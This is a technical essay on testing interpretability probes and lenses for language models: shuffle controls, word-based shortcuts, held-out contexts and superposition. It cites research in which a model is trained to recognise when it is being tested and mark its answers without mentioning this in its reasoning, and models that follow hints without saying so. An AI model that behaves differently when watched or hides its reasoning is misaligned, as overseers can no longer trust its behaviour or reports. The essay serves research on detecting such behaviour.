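Shuffling the labels shows what score the whole procedure can produce when there is nothing to find. Researchers should repeat every step with the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, because a control that skips this choice will score too low. They should also shuffle within each context. If a model refuses 90% of requests in one context and 10% in another, a probe that only recognises the context can predict refusals with 90% accuracy. Shuffling within contexts preserves these rates, so the control can also score well by recognising the context, and any remaining gap between the probe and the control must come from something else.

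Researchers can test whether the grouping matters by shuffling the context assignments. They move each text to a random group, keeping its real label and the group sizes unchanged, then refit one probe per group. They repeat this 999 times. If context were irrelevant, the probes for the real groups would predict new texts better than those for all 999 random groupings only 1 time in 1,000. Training accuracy is useless for this comparison because a probe can fit the noise in a small group perfectly, whether the group is real or random.

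With clusters of activations, separate maps may pass the shuffling test only because they approximate a single curve in straight pieces. Suppose the output is $x^2$, where $x$ is one number in the activation. The derivative is $2x$, which has the same sign as $x$. If we cluster by $x$, separate maps will do much better than one map, and random groups will not, even though nothing else in the text affects the output.

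A pooled probe with about as many parameters as the separate probes can help rule this out. The 40 probes from earlier have 163,840 weights, and a network with 40 hidden units has that many input weights plus 40 output weights. If the network is given only the activation and does as well on new texts as the 40 probes, the gain may come from curvature. If the separate probes do better because they use a known label that isn't in the activation, such as an instruction that comes later, context is a better explanation. The network must also be well trained, since a poorly trained one would make context look more important than it is.

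### Common words and telltale words

The LessWrong post that verified the J-lens's derivatives on GPT-2 also tested its readouts on 60 held-out prompts by checking how high the lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Refitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

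The result seemed to change when the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrices, and the J-lens won in 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. These are reasonable guesses for the next token in almost any text, so a lens can score well by predicting them almost regardless of its input. The held-out prompts could not expose this because the same guesses work there too. A better check would be to give the lens an activation from an unrelated prompt. If its score barely falls, it is using little information from the activation.

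The replication is weaker evidence against the J-lens itself. The J-lens also came last at next-token prediction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its losses on later tokens, up to five positions ahead, are harder to dismiss, because it is meant to find words that the model may produce later. But GPT-2 is small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The J-lens's performance in the post also depended heavily on one setting. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the fit improved its average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, although it still lost in every layer.

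Probes can also rely on words in the prompt. A reader who commented on the review that Anthropic requested of its paper described a test of this, with criteria fixed before seeing the results. The test used a ready-made J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes follows hints without saying so. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746 and a simple classifier that weights words by how often they occur scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the required margin, so the test did not show that the lens provided any information beyond the text itself.

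The comment also reports a control that used the same questions without the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so the hidden behaviour could no longer explain a good score. The lens scored 0.591 (confidence interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the reader describes as chance. However, the score appears to be an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance would then be 0.5, which is below the whole interval, so some of the original 0.746 may come from the questions themselves.

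In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words had a much larger effect. Across several language models, the AUC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, but if they had only lost information, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the probes nearly always ranked benign prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, presumably because the removal changed the two groups in different ways. The paper also uses a cleaner test, which compares benign and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary. Ordinary probes had trouble with these too, and training on such pairs helped in a pilot study.

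Training a separate probe for each context makes this shortcut easier, because each probe needs only one word that happens to mark the label in its context. The same word will probably appear in held-out texts of the same kind, so passing an ordinary held-out test doesn't rule out the shortcut.

Some probes do use more than the wording of the input. *Structured but Silent* (2026) fitted probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The table shows the percentage of requests each method got entirely right.

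| Method | Ordinary test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Probe on Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes lost about a third of their accuracy, so they evidently depend on wording. But their lead over the best text-only method grew from 8 percentage points to more than 20. An ordinary held-out test would have overstated the probes' accuracy while understating their advantage over text-only methods.

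### Fixing choices before seeing the results

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* fixed some choices in advance and made others afterwards. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised that someone was testing it, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labelled each prompt. The researchers then tried to predict this label from earlier activations, using linear probes, the J-lens and another language model trained to answer questions about activations.

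They fitted all three methods to the original model, which had not learned what the sign meant. For the J-lens, they averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from Anthropic's paper rather than chosen by score. For the probes, they selected layers using a separate set of labels from the original model. But they also tried 22 ways of turning J-lens readouts into a score, at 11 positions, and reported the best combination, which had a median AUC of 0.717 over four collections of prompts. The readout based on Anthropic's word list reached only 0.531 at the same position.

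The best J-lens readout had an AUC of 0.821 on real user conversations (confidence interval 0.790 to 0.851). Picking the best of 242 combinations can't on its own produce a result that far from chance. But on another collection, the readout's AUC was 0.516. The researchers conclude that none of the methods detects the behaviour reliably.

To account for selection in their language-model method, the researchers picked the best of 18 readouts separately for the trained and untrained versions. This reduced the trained version's advantage in median AUC from 0.270 to 0.052. They had first compared the two versions on the readout that worked best with training, which scored 0.632 with training and 0.362 without it. The untrained version's own best readout scored 0.580.

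Even an AUC near 1 can be misleading. On a collection of reasoning problems called BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" was enough to predict the sign with an AUC of 0.973. One direction, fitted to prompts that state whether the model is under evaluation, scored 0.931 on BBH but between 0.443 and 0.494 on the other three collections. Comparing problems that begin with the same word would show whether this direction had detected the model's recognition of a test or just the format of the prompt. Testing it on new BBH problems would not, because they would have the same two formats.

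On user conversations, the same direction predicted the sign no better than chance (AUC 0.477). Yet steering along it one way raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. A direction can therefore affect the output even if ordinary differences along it don't predict what the model will do. Held-out accuracy, whether high or low, can't replace the two-context intervention test.

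### New texts and new contexts

Researchers can test a probe on new texts from the same context and on texts from new contexts. If the probe has found a real relation, it should work on new texts from the same context. If it doesn't, it has probably overfit to its training examples. A probe that fails only in new contexts may still have found a real relation that is specific to the original context.

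In the film review example, a probe fitted under the instruction to report the reviewer's opinion learns that praise predicts the answer "good". It should work on new reviews with that instruction. If the instruction asks for the opposite opinion, the probe should get every answer wrong, because praise now predicts the answer "bad". If a probe works only on the 500 reviews used to fit it, it has overfitted, and its failure on new reviews is unrelated to the instruction.

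A probe's failure in a new context doesn't prove that the effect is context-specific, though. The new context may lack the telltale word the probe relied on, or the model may represent the same concept differently there. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studies a case in which combining concepts causes the failure. It assumes that an activation is a sum of directions for the concepts present, and that there are more concepts than dimensions (superposition), so the directions have to overlap.

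Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, with directions (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each text contains two of the concepts. A probe has to detect the first concept.

| Concepts present | Activation | Correct answer | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | Yes | Training |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | No | Training |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 1.5) | Yes | Test |

The "no" activation lies exactly halfway between the two "yes" activations, so a linear score that is positive at (1.5, 0.5) and negative at (1, 1) is even lower at (0.5, 1.5). Every probe that is perfect in training therefore misclassifies the unseen combination, although all three concepts appeared in training and the three activations are easy to tell apart. More training texts with the same two combinations would not help.

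Nonlinear methods can do better if only a few concepts are present at a time. For a million concepts with 100 present, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Both figures are rough because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors, but a typical width of 4,096 lies between them. It is less certain how often the problem occurs in real models. One of their alternatives beat probes on the raw activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

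Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts, but two versions of their paper give different explanations. The March 2026 preprint attributes the failure to the directions that the autoencoders learn. The peer-reviewed version attributes it to the fixed formula that converts activations into features, and reports that replacing this formula helps even when the directions stay the same. According to both versions, a linear probe can fail on new combinations of concepts.

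Researchers can test for overfitting by holding out combinations of concept and context while keeping each concept and each context in the training data. For example, they might train the probe on English and German legal texts and English recipes, then test it on German recipes. If the probe fails only on the German recipes, this does not necessarily mean that the effects differ between law and cooking. To check, researchers would need to fit another probe to German recipes and compare interventions along the two probes' directions.

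A held-out context can also show that a result depends on a property shared by all the original data, such as text length. Elie's experiments measured how long a small change in a middle layer keeps affecting later tokens. In 128-token texts from a Qwen model, the effect 96 tokens later was 56% of the effect 12 tokens later. In 4,096-token texts it was 26%. When the agent combined the distances into ordinary pooled lenses for two models, these correlated with the standard lenses at 0.996 and 0.987. More 128-token texts would have seemed to confirm that the effect persists, and comparing whole lenses would not have revealed the difference between short and long texts.

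Holding out whole contexts can test whether a probe that generates its weights from a description of the context has learned a general rule or only a list of maps for familiar contexts. If it has learned a rule, the map it generates for a new context should match the effects measured there. The description must come from the new context's text or instruction, not from its results. A set of separate maps, one per context, can't make a prediction for a held-out context without borrowing a map from another context.

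If the context-specific maps are inaccurate, a pooled map may work better even where contexts differ. In *JLD*, a lens pooled over natural images had a rank correlation of 0.861 with human judgements on 1,000 pairs of images, compared with 0.679 for sensitivities estimated separately for each reference image. This shows that a map specific to one input can do worse than an average on data that neither was fitted to. It doesn't show that pooled maps are better at measuring context-specific effects in language models, because the result concerns vision and a judgement that people make in similar ways about many images.

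The strength of a test on new contexts depends mainly on the number of contexts, not the number of texts. If a probe works in all of eight independently chosen new contexts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in other contexts of that kind is 31%. If it works in all of 40, the limit is 7%. Adding thousands of texts from the original eight contexts would make each result more precise but leave the 31% limit almost unchanged.
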